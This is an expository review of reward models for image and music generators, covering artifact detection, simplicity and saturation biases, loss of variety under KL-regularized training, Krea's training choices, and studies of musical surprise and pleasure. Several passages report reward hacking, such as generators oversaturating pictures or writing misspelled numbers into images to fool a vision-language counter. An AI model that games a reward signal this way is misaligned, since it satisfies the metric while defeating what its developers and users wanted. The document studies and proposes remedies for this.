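To find out why training allowed these errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but human judges had found visible errors, or artifacts, in only one. The table shows how often each model scored the clean picture higher, with a tie counting as half.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
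|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor (Aesthetic Score) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2's result is consistent with guessing. The LAION predictor's is worse than guessing, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The two pictures in a pair differed in more than the errors, so the faulty pictures may have had other features that raised their scores, such as brighter colours. Damaging one object in a picture and leaving everything else unchanged would be a cleaner test.

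HPSv2's near-chance result makes it look more like a measure of perceptual fluency than of fluency in the wider sense. An extra limb hardly affects a picture's contrast, symmetry or file size, so a score based on perceptual fluency should barely change. But a misshapen racket is harder to recognise, so a score based on how easily people make sense of a picture should fall. However, a model that had learned a lot about subject matter but little about anatomy could produce the same result. HPSv2's raters may also have missed some errors when choosing quickly.

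ArtifactReward, the model that did best, is Hong and colleagues' error penalty. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts and calculated the reward from the probabilities of its two possible answers:

reward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the probability of "yes" is 0.2 and that of "no" is 0.6, the reward is 0.75. To improve the question, a program repeatedly examined the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures and revised the wording. If those pictures overlap with the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy is probably too high. The final wording includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. Without that instruction, the penalty could teach a generator to avoid melting watches as well as misshapen rackets.

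### Whether hacking leads to simple pictures

A generator might raise a fluency-based score by making simple, regular pictures. In one experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for smaller JPEG files, which amounts to optimising for simplicity alone. The generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When they rewarded larger files instead, it added sharp edges and fine noise until nothing recognisable remained.

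Clark and colleagues got similar results with a reward based on how little JPEG compression changed a picture. Their pictures had single-colour backgrounds and little fine detail. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) found that training for smaller files also made pictures darker.

If rewards trained on human preferences measured only simplicity, they should have similar effects, but mostly they do not.

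| Reward | Pictures after strong optimisation |
|---|---|
| Small JPEG file | Plain backgrounds and smoothed subjects |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Simple scenes centred on requested objects, with some objects distorted or duplicated |
| LAION predictor | Artistic drawings instead of naturalistic pictures, and eventually near-identical images |
| HPSv2 | Oversaturated, less photorealistic pictures with some distorted objects |
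| PickScore, HPSv2 and LAION predictor together | Detailed, stylised pictures, even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing |
| UnifiedReward | Unnaturally dark pictures |

The combined reward is the clearest evidence against a general preference for simplicity, because it added detail even when the user had asked for little. The simplest scenes came from rewards for recognisable objects and for matching the prompt. Similarly, when Black and colleagues rewarded pictures that LLaVA, a vision-language model, described in words close to the prompt, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artworks. The researchers suggest that simple, cartoon-like pictures may be easier for LLaVA to recognise, but also that scenes such as a dolphin riding a bicycle may be more common as cartoons in the generator's training data.

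Added texture can also raise a score. The survey of GRPO describes research that traces some reward hacking to excess random noise during image generation. The noise leaves grain in the finished image, which reward models may score as desirable detail. A model that rewarded simplicity should give such an image a lower score.

Other evidence is more ambiguous. *PAST* (2026) lists loss of detail and uniform patterns among the effects of reward hacking, but it also lists distorted structures, and it does not link each effect to a particular reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that one generator added unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. The drift could reflect simplicity, since anime often has flat colours and clean outlines, but adding people usually makes a scene more complicated.

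The images produced by optimising for the LAION reward are nearly identical to one another, which is a different kind of regularity, since each image can still be intricate. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that unrestricted maximisation reduces variety even when the reward has no flaws, so repetition alone does not show that the reward scores simple pictures higher.

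These findings don't rule out perceptual fluency as a whole. Strong colour and contrast can make objects easier to see, so HPSv2's pictures could be saturated because its score rewards visibility more than simplicity. Most of these descriptions also rely on researchers looking at sample pictures. Experimenters could calculate file size, contrast and symmetry for pictures from each stage of training and time how quickly people recognise them. If HPSv2's score kept rising as recognition became slower, it would be rewarding something other than ease of recognition.

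### Why extreme pictures are weak evidence

Even with those measurements, the final pictures would not reliably show how a model scores ordinary ones. Suppose people's liking for a picture rises with its saturation up to 5 and falls beyond that, following −(saturation − 5)². A reward model fits a straight line to people's ratings of pictures with saturations from 1 to 4.

| Saturation | People's liking | Model's score |
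|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | −15 |
| 2 | −9 | −10 |
| 3 | −4 | −5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −25 | 30 |

The model ranks the four rated pictures correctly, and its scores correlate with people's liking at 0.98. But a generator trained to maximise the score will keep adding colour past a saturation of 5. At 10, its picture has the highest score in the table and people like it least. A model that had learned the true curve would rank the four rated pictures in the same order, but a generator optimised against it would stop at 5. The picture at 10 therefore shows how the first model extrapolates, not how well it scores the kinds of picture that people rated.

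In this example, the final picture correctly shows that the score rises with saturation. It could be more misleading about a feature that hardly varied among the rated pictures. If none of those pictures had grain from the generation process, the ratings put no limit on how much grain could raise the score.

The final pictures also depend on more than the reward model. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates made pictures less dark, although the reward model had not changed. Some reward hacking exploits a very specific weakness. When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that LLaVA scored as showing the right number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This does not show that LLaVA normally counts animals by reading captions.

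Optimising against HPSv2 made pictures more colourful or oversaturated with three different generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Janus-Pro and FLUX.1-dev), so the reward model itself is probably responsible. Its scores for ordinary pictures probably rise with saturation too, though we can't tell by how much from the optimised pictures.

Pictures from early in training are better evidence because they still resemble the ones people rated. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports that PickScore, which was not used in training, rose with the training reward at first, then levelled off or fell. Early changes are more likely to reflect something that people also like, although PickScore is only a prediction of human choices.

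The same caution applies to experiments that optimise the starting noise and leave the generator unchanged, including those in which people's apparent race or gender shifted. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) showed that optimisation can push the noise away from the random pattern the generator was trained to start from, which makes the pictures less realistic. Hwang, Kim and Sung added a penalty that keeps the noise statistically close to that pattern. Experimenters could use such a penalty to check whether a change in the pictures persists when the noise stays close to the pattern.

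### Ways to limit reward hacking

The oldest remedies keep the generator close to its original state by stopping training early or penalising changes to its predictions. Clark and colleagues also tried weakening the changes after training. Their method, DRaFT, stores the changes in a separate set of weights, so multiplying those weights by 0.75, for example, keeps only part of the change. When they trained generators on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the improvement carried over, weakening the changes worked better than stopping early or adding a penalty. None of the three methods corrects the reward model's mistakes.

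In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training also goes wrong because it ignores differences between prompts. They made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest achievable score varied between prompts. A plain line drawing, for instance, might have a lower maximum score than a fantasy castle. If training keeps rewarding higher scores for both, the generator may eventually have to add things that do not belong in the line drawing. This could explain why Clark and colleagues' generator added detail to simple drawings, though neither study tested this.

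Ba and colleagues blame the use of one target score for every prompt, but the problem is that the formula they criticise gives no signal to stop when a prompt reaches its ceiling. The loss in that formula is a constant minus the reward, so changing the constant doesn't affect the direction or strength of training. Their solution provides a stopping signal by generating many pictures for each prompt in advance and using the best combinations of scores as targets. People preferred the resulting pictures nearly 80% of the time.

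They also argue that less accurate reward models are easier to hack. When they trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score, that score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps while its HPS score fell by 2.8%. CLIP predicted human preferences correctly 60% of the time in their test, compared with 73% for HPS and 88% for HP, the detail-rewarding network that Ba's team had built earlier. But one of the test's datasets came from that earlier project and treats more detailed pictures as better. This favours HP, so the comparison is weak evidence that HP would be harder to hack.

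Other developers add separate checks. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example in which a picture optimised for HPSv3 looked attractive and scored highly but missed details of the prompt. The paper's method instead scores pictures against written rules. These are easier to inspect than a single number, but they cover only the faults that a person or program has included.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines several of these approaches. It uses PickScore and a new preference model trained on about five million votes comparing pictures from more than 100 generators. Separate rewards check for requested content and penalise unwanted additions and known forms of hacking. While training the preference model, the developers randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise.

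Those random changes to brightness, contrast and colour alter some of the properties that contribute to perceptual fluency. If the two pictures in a pair receive different changes but the recorded vote stays the same, brightness and contrast become less useful for predicting which picture won, and the model has to rely more on other features. Training the same model with and without the changes would show how much its accuracy depends on these properties. The changes would not remove all perceptual fluency, though, because they do not affect symmetry or simplicity of layout.

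## Measuring homogenization and finding its cause

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs across samples, prompts or users. Long optimisation against the LAION score produces an extreme case, in which the pictures are nearly identical. One explanation, from fluency theory, is that typical pictures are easy to process, so a reward for ease should pull a generator towards the average of each category. But generators lose variety for many other reasons, some of which don't involve a reward model.

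### How to measure variety

Most measures start by turning each picture into an embedding. The simplest is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between every two pictures in a set. The Vendi score instead estimates how many different pictures the set effectively contains. An experimenter fills an n × n table with the similarity of every two pictures, divides each entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and reflect how the set splits into groups. The score is:

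Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue. The table compares the two measures for sets of four pictures, with distance defined as one minus similarity.

| Set of four pictures | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one picture | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies of one picture and one unrelated picture | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated pictures | 0.67 | 2 |
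| Four pictures, each with a similarity of 1/3 to the others | 0.67 | 3.46 |
| Four unrelated pictures | 1 | 4 |

Mean pairwise distance can be the same for two pairs of identical pictures as for four different pictures that have something in common. The Vendi score distinguishes the two sets. Neither measure takes quality into account, so four unrelated bad pictures would get the highest possible Vendi score.

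Both also depend on the embedding. If it mostly reflects subject matter, ten portraits in ten styles will score as similar. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore tracks both the average perceptual difference between pictures made from the same prompt and the variance of features from DINO, a network trained on images without captions. The DINO variance reflects variety in what the pictures show.

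Experimenters can also ask people to judge variety. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), which tests a way of recovering variety by adjusting a generator's starting noise, participants saw two grids of four pictures and chose the more varied one. The study used 80 prompts and collected ten judgements for each pairing. These judgements are a useful check on an embedding, but someone who sees pictures for only one prompt can't tell whether the generator uses the same style for all prompts.

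A generator might make eight quite different images of castles, all with the same glossy finish, and then give that finish to dogs and kitchens. Comparing the castles with one another would not reveal that the style is shared across subjects, and comparing castles with dogs would mostly measure the difference in subject, so the experimenter needs a separate measure of style.

Variety can also fall across users without any one user noticing. Suppose 100 people ask for a castle and each gets the same four unrelated pictures. The pooled set of 400 pictures has a Vendi score of 4, the same as each person's set. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research showing a similar effect in writing, where AI help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

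The same paper counts a language model as collapsed only if its outputs are more alike than those of the target it should match, and it finds that some models are too varied. This kind of baseline is useful for pictures too. If a generator mangles one picture in ten, training that removes the mangled ones will reduce variety, and few users would object. Experimenters should therefore compare the trained generator with a reference set, such as photographs that fit the same captions, as well as with the version from before that training.

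### Why even a perfect reward narrows output

Suppose a reward model gives every picture x exactly the right score, r(x). A developer wants a high average score but also wants the generator to stay close to the base model, which makes picture x with probability p₀(x). A common way to combine the two aims is to choose the new probabilities p(x) that maximise:

Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

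The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, grows as the generator departs from the base model, and b sets how much that costs. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative for each picture to zero gives:

r(x) − b (ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(x), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in its proof, gives:

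p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b)

The best generator therefore multiplies each picture's original probability by a number that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a base model makes pictures in three styles, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and people's average liking for them is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With b = 0.1, the multipliers are exp(10), exp(8) and exp(5), or about 22,026, 2,981 and 148. Multiplying these by the original shares and rescaling to total 100% gives new shares of about 92%, 7.5% and 0.25%.

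The last column of the next table is the Vendi score if the three styles have nothing in common.

| Penalty b | Style A (reward 1.0) | Style B (0.8) | Style C (0.5) | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 57.7% | 28.3% | 14.0% | 2.59 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.25% | 1.33 |
| 0.02 | 99.997% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 1.00 |

This calculation doesn't depend on why people like style A. If C were the hardest style to process and the rewards were reversed, with 1.0 for C and 0.5 for A, the same formula with b = 0.1 would give C 82% of the output. A reward for difficult art would also homogenize a generator, so homogenization alone is not evidence that a reward model measures fluency.

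Two papers disagree about how much the penalty protects variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the penalised optimum, every option the base model could produce has a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a user who asks for four pictures has a 59% chance of seeing style C from the base model but about a 1% chance after training with b = 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. This explanation fits the table better, since the protection depends almost entirely on b.

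GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) go further in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that with common settings, including a weak penalty or equal rewards, even the ideal result is concentrated on a few outcomes. Equal rewards leave the base model's proportions unchanged. If two styles get the same reward and the base model makes 99 pictures in one for every picture in the other, a perfectly trained generator does the same.

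A different training goal can keep more variety with the same reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare outcomes count for more. The resulting shares are proportional to the rewards, about 43%, 35% and 22% in the example, and the effective number of styles is 2.89 instead of 1.33.

Homogenization can show which styles training pushes a model toward. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = b ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) plus a constant, so the change in the logarithm of each style's share reflects its reward. An experimenter could count how often each kind of picture appears before and after training, then test whether the change follows measured ease of processing, subject matter or both. Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the recovered rewards would be rough.

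The experimenter could also run a control, giving each style an arbitrary fixed reward with the same spread as the real scores and training the generator until it had moved as far from the base model as in the run with real scores. If variety fell as much in both runs, the experimenter could infer little from the drop about what the reward model had learned.

### Variety before and after preference training

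Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward, using four training methods, including their own, D²-Align. They tested each version on 3,200 prompts, with 800 each for faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. The prompts contained explicit instructions for different results, such as a black-and-white picture or a particular style.

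| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Faces (lower is more varied) | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

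DanceGRPO reduced style coverage by 27% and Flow-GRPO by 75%. These two methods also raised the HPSv2.1 score the most, as expected from the formula. SRPO increased variety on three of the four measures, but its HPSv2.1 score fell below the starting point, so it had barely optimised that score.

D²-Align is harder to fit into this pattern, because it raised both the score and all four measures of variety. Chen and colleagues had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. They therefore froze the generator while learning a small shift to the prompt's embedding that would correct the scores, then trained the generator on the corrected scores. If their explanation is right, much of the usual loss of variety comes from specific biases in HPSv2.1, such as its higher scores for glossy pictures, and would not occur with a better reward. Alternatively,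 the correction may simply weaken the training. The shift was optimized to give the highest corrected scores to pictures the generator could already make, which may have left less to gain by changing them.

The test also measures whether a generator follows the prompt, which is different from how much its pictures for that prompt vary. A generator that ignores a request for a black-and-white picture loses points for tone even if its colour pictures vary widely. In this respect the results resemble those of the conflict test, in which generators trained on preference scores changed less when a prompt asked them to break the usual standards. Chen and colleagues designed both the test and the method that did best on it.

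Adding CLIP, a second reward for matching the prompt, raised Flow-GRPO's coverage of styles from 0.044 to 0.133 but lowered DanceGRPO's from 0.130 to 0.108. Both remained below the untrained model's 0.179, so the second reward was not enough to restore the styles.

Generators can lose variety in this way without a separate reward model. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization* studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on the preference pairs themselves. It reports that ordinary DPO progressively narrows the range of pictures, that its own method keeps more variety, and that the gap between the two widens during training. The narrowing is unsurprising, because DPO is derived from the same penalised objective, but it means that replacing the reward model with raw human choices would not by itself solve the problem.

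### Other causes and how to isolate them

Preference training is usually one of the last stages in making a generator, so earlier stages may already have removed much of the variety. According to *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026), FLUX.1-dev's pictures vary too little even before any further training. The paper's remedy, which changes only how the generator samples, makes layouts and colours more varied with little change in how well the pictures match the prompt. The generator could evidently already make these more varied pictures but seldom did, as with style C in the worked example.

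Each suspected cause needs its own comparison, with everything else held fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic filtering of training data | Train two generators on equal numbers of pictures from one collection, one set chosen by score and the other at random |
| A narrow fine-tuning set | Fine-tune the same base model on a narrow set and on a varied set of the same size |
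| Preference training | Test the versions saved just before and just after it, with the same prompts and settings |
| Guidance | Use one generator and the same starting noise at several guidance strengths |
| Prompt rewriting | Give one generator the users' own prompts and then the rewritten ones |
| Training on generated images | Replace some photographs in a training set with generated ones, keeping the subjects and the total the same |

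Filtering alone can remove a whole style. A developer who kept only WikiArt pictures with a LAION score of at least 6 would discard every abstract painting in the audit. A generator trained on the rest might never make one, even without any preference training. The reward model would still be the cause, through its effect on the training data.

Guidance is a setting that users can change after training. At each step, the generator predicts a cleaner picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

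guided prediction = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At g = 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction given the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from pictures in general, which usually improves the match with the prompt but reduces variety. If a developer tests the base model at g = 1 and the trained model at g = 4, they will mistakenly attribute an effect of guidance to preference training.

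Keeping g the same doesn't fully solve this. Lee and colleagues ran Krea 2's reinforcement learning without guidance and found that its unguided pictures soon came much closer to guided ones, so the training may have built in some of what guidance normally does. Testing the base and trained models at several guidance strengths would show whether the trained model is less varied at every strength, or only as varied as the base model with more guidance.

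Training on generated images may also cause homogenization. Lee and colleagues excluded them from Krea 2's pretraining because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's output, and they say such images tend to be easier to learn. *Imagen 3*, Google's report on an earlier image generator, also describes removing them to avoid artifacts and biases. If a generator picks up whatever is easiest for a network to learn, its pictures could become simpler and more regular even if nobody rewarded ease. This would look like the effect of a reward for fluency in a test that used only the final pictures.

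### Loops without a reward model

Repeated copying can also remove variety. In an image–caption loop, a generator makes a picture from a prompt, another model describes the picture, and the description becomes the next prompt. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) started such a loop with the prompt "a happy day". The pictures drifted from a wedding photoshoot to a generic walk in a garden, although each still fit the original prompt. No model in the loop scored the pictures for beauty.

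*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) measured how fast such loops settle, using prompts and photographs of people showing different emotions. From the second round onward, the CLIP similarity between one picture and the next was generally above 0.75. The main exception was the loop that started from text about happiness. This is evidence that each loop settles, but not that different loops settle on common motifs, since a loop that stayed on a lighthouse and another that stayed on a violin would both have high similarity. To test for common motifs, researchers would have to start loops from many unrelated prompts and compare their final pictures with each other.

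When developers also retrain the generator on its own output, variety falls because rare styles can drop out of the training sample by chance. Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures are woodcuts, and the next version learns from 100 randomly chosen pictures. The chance that the sample contains no woodcuts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a style missing from the sample is unlikely to return. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a mathematical model of text and image generators that learn from each other. If the text generator stays fixed, the variety of pictures for each text decays exponentially. For example, if 90% of the variety remained after each round, about 12% would be left after 20 rounds.

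*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) suggests that how these loops behave depends on how compressible the training pictures are. A network can describe simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, with far fewer numbers than varied photographs. This link between compressibility and behaviour is a conjecture from a few datasets. If it holds, simple pictures could dominate because networks copy them reliably, whether or not people enjoy looking at them.

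These loops are a useful warning. They contain no reward model, but developers may have used aesthetic scores to filter the generator's training data or to tune it before the loop began, which could explain the tendency toward pleasant gardens. Running the same loop with a base model trained on unfiltered pictures, and again after preference training, would separate the two influences.

### Krea's experience

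Krea sells its image model, Krea 2, mainly on variety, and describes most other image models as giving users something polished and safe. It therefore has a commercial interest in its account of how a generator loses variety, though the account is unusually detailed.

In 2025 Krea built FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs (BFL), the developer of FLUX. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and says it was meant to produce more realistic and diverse pictures without the oversaturated "AI look". Krea's developers reported in their write-up that the LAION predictor strongly favoured pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, very soft textures and bright images. The last three fit perceptual fluency fairly well, because they could make a subject easier to see by separating it from its surroundings and removing distracting detail. The preference for women does not fit perceptual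 fluency, but it agrees with what the audit found in captions.

The developers also blamed the mixing of tastes. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of their findings, combining very different preferences produced bland compromises, with simple symmetrical compositions and soft textures. A reward for fluency might produce these features, but averaging could produce them without one. If one group wants stark fashion photographs and another wants crowded fantasy scenes, a generator trained on both may produce images that neither group dislikes. Krea responded by fine-tuning on pictures chosen to fit a clear artistic direction, and fewer than a million were enough. This also narrows the output, but towards a style that the developers chose.

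For Krea 2, released in 2026, Lee and colleagues introduced their light aesthetic filtering only as training moved to higher resolutions, and they never used the scores to sample high-scoring images more often. They also grouped images by subject and sampled from the groups to keep rare subjects in the training data. Since they made these changes together and published no measurements of variety, we can't tell from the report how much the lighter filtering helped.

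Krea has released two versions of the model, a base version called Raw and a faster one called Turbo, so outside researchers could compare the variety of their pictures. The difference would at best give an upper limit on the effect of preference training, because Turbo was also changed to make pictures in fewer steps.

The most informative case is Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed prompt. Lee and colleagues trained it with rewards for picture quality and faithfulness to the request. They found that an expander can learn one safe style that reliably scores well, so they added a diversity reward. The system makes pictures from several expansions of the same request, embeds them with DINOv3, and gives a higher reward when the embeddings are further apart.

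Lee and colleagues then tried reducing the weight of the diversity reward during training. Once it became too small, the pictures quickly lost variety, so the team kept the reward active throughout. They give no figures, but this was close to a controlled comparison because the training process was otherwise similar. It supports the prediction that rewards for quality and accuracy won't preserve variety on their own. The collapse occurred in the language model that wrote the prompts, but an experimenter who looked only at the finished pictures could easily have blamed the image model.

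## Running the tests on music

Listeners hear music in order, so how easily they process it depends partly on how well they can predict the next note or chord. Predictability gives researchers a measure of fluency for music that doesn't involve asking people what they like.

### Surprise and uncertainty

The surprise of a note or chord, in bits, depends on how probable it was:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the event, given what came before)

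A chord with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. Uncertainty is the average surprise expected from the next chord before it arrives. It is calculated by multiplying each possible chord's surprise by its probability and adding up the results. The table compares two points in a song.

| What could come next | Surprise of the likeliest chord | Surprise of a chord with probability 1/16 | Uncertainty |
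|---|---|---|---|
| One chord with probability 13/16, three with 1/16 each | 0.30 bits | 4 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Sixteen chords with probability 1/16 each | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |

A chord with 4 bits of surprisal is about four times as surprising as the average at the first point, where the listener had good reason to expect something else, and exactly average at the second.

The probabilities usually come from a program called IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music). It learns which notes or chords tend to follow which, both from a large collection of music and from the piece it is analysing. Its estimates therefore reflect how typical the piece is of a style and how much it repeats itself. They don't reflect sound quality, so a muffled recording gets the same surprise values as a clear recording of the same notes, although the clear one is easier to hear.

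### How listeners respond to surprise

In *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019) calculated the surprise and uncertainty of 80,000 chords in US Billboard pop songs. They then played the chord progressions from 30 of the songs, without the melodies or words, to 39 people, who moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord. Listeners tended to find a chord pleasant if it was surprising when they had been fairly certain what was coming, or if it was expected when they had been uncertain.

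*Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses the same ratings and reports standardised effects on pleasantness of −0.319 for surprise, −0.139 for uncertainty and −0.118 for their product. The next table uses these effects to predict the pleasantness, in standard deviations from average, of chords one standard deviation above or below average in surprise and uncertainty.

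| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low surprise | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| High surprise | −0.06 | −0.58 |

Surprise lowers pleasantness much less when uncertainty is low, which agrees with the 2019 result. But the expected chord is still more pleasant in both columns. With these figures, extra surprise would raise pleasantness only where uncertainty was more than about 2.7 standard deviations below average, which must be rare. Predictability alone therefore matches most of the pattern.

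The 2023 paper also found an effect in the opposite direction. A model of short-term hearing compared each chord with a fading memory of the sounds just before it. Chords that differed more from those sounds were more pleasant, by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of difference. If perceptual fluency were all that mattered, listeners should have preferred chords that sounded like the ones they had just heard.

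Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, studied whole melodies. They played 43 people 55 excerpts of real music, each about 30 seconds long and performed by a synthesised flute, and asked them to rate their liking from 1 to 7. Liking followed an inverted U as a melody's average surprise increased, but the curve was shallow. It explained 26.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 25.3% for a straight line, and both figures include differences between listeners. Based on the published coefficients, the peak was about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so liking fell as surprise increased over most of the range.

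The evidence that surprise and uncertainty interact was weaker in this study (p = 0.06). People liked the most predictable melodies best when uncertainty was high, but liked melodies of low and medium surprise about equally when uncertainty was low.

In a second experiment, 27 people heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. The inverted U appeared again, and liking fell over the seven hearings. The decline is hard to explain with a simple fluency account, since a melody should get easier to process each time, though the listeners may just have got bored.

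*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, a later paper from Gold's group, describes the chord study as an independent replication. The listeners and the music were different, but both studies used IDyOM, and its developer, Marcus Pearce, co-wrote both. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* provides more independent support. Its participants learned melodies from an artificial musical grammar, then found notes of intermediate probability the most pleasant. Less creative participants preferred more probable notes, so part of the response to surprise is individual taste.

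The direction of the interaction is also unsettled. MindBlog's *Predictability and the pleasure of music* (2025) quotes a newer study in which Mas-Herrero and colleagues conclude that small surprises suit very predictable tunes, while a melody already full of surprises may need bigger ones. Gold's listeners, by contrast, seemed to want more predictability when uncertainty was high.

A music reward model can be tested against the human pattern in these results, but the test is demanding because a score that simply fell as surprise rose would nearly match that pattern. To distinguish such a score from one that reflects the listeners' full response, experimenters would need many pieces, including very predictable ones and ones with a clear surprise in a predictable setting.

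### What the raters judged

The two main music models learn from several separate ratings, whereas most image reward models learn only from judgements about which picture is better. Some of the music ratings are close to direct questions about how easy the music is to process.

For Audiobox Aesthetics, Tjandra and colleagues asked raters four questions about each clip, with answers from 1 to 10:

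- Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity, noise, balance between high and low frequencies, and smooth changes in volume.
- Production complexity is the number of components in the sound. A solo piano is simple and a symphony is complex.
- Enjoyment is the rater's own response. The guidelines suggest considering emotional impact, the performer's skill, and whether the piece is creative and original.
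- Usefulness is how likely the rater would be to use the clip when making a video.

Production quality is the score closest to perceptual fluency, while the enjoyment question lets raters count interest as well as pleasure. The two scores are hard to separate, however. On a test set of real music, the model's enjoyment score correlated at 0.750 with people's enjoyment ratings, and its production quality score, trained on a question about technical matters, correlated with the same ratings at 0.664. This doesn't mean that clarity caused the enjoyment, because well-recorded music may also be better performed. The complexity score had no correlation with enjoyment (0.001), though people could still enjoy moderately complex music most, since an inverted U can also produce a correlation near zero.

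For SongEval, Yao and colleagues had four musically trained people rate each full-length song on five qualities. A song is coherent if its sections join smoothly and keep a consistent mood, and memorable if it has a catchy melody, rhythm or line that people can remember after one hearing. Its structure is clear if listeners can recognise the verse, chorus and other sections. The raters also judged whether the singer's breathing and phrasing sounded natural, and how much they enjoyed the song overall.

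Coherence, memorability and clarity of structure all describe music that is easy to follow, so a predictor that learned these labels perfectly would measure fluency to a good degree. The definitions still allow for novelty, since an unusual structure can get a high rating if it is clear.

The best predictor trained on SongEval correlated with the human ratings at about 0.91. A simpler measure, the singer's vocal range, correlated with ratings of overall musicality at 0.751, which was higher than the correlation for any of the Audiobox scores. Yao and colleagues explain that vocal range is good for detecting whether a song has any singing. They had deliberately included some faulty songs, such as incomplete or speech-like ones, so part of the 0.91 may come from distinguishing faulty songs from the rest.

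### Why pop scores highest

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* that the five scores from SongEval's predictor all correlated with one another above 0.95, so a high score for clear structure is nearly the same as a high score for musicality. Yao and colleagues had warned that the dimensions overlap. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* includes test songs with one quality degraded, such as memorable songs with poor coherence, which could show whether newer predictors score the qualities separately.

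Zhang and colleagues then looked at genre in the training data.

| Genre | Songs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pop | 1,131 | 3.50 |
| Country | 106 | 3.43 |
| World | 16 | 3.23 |
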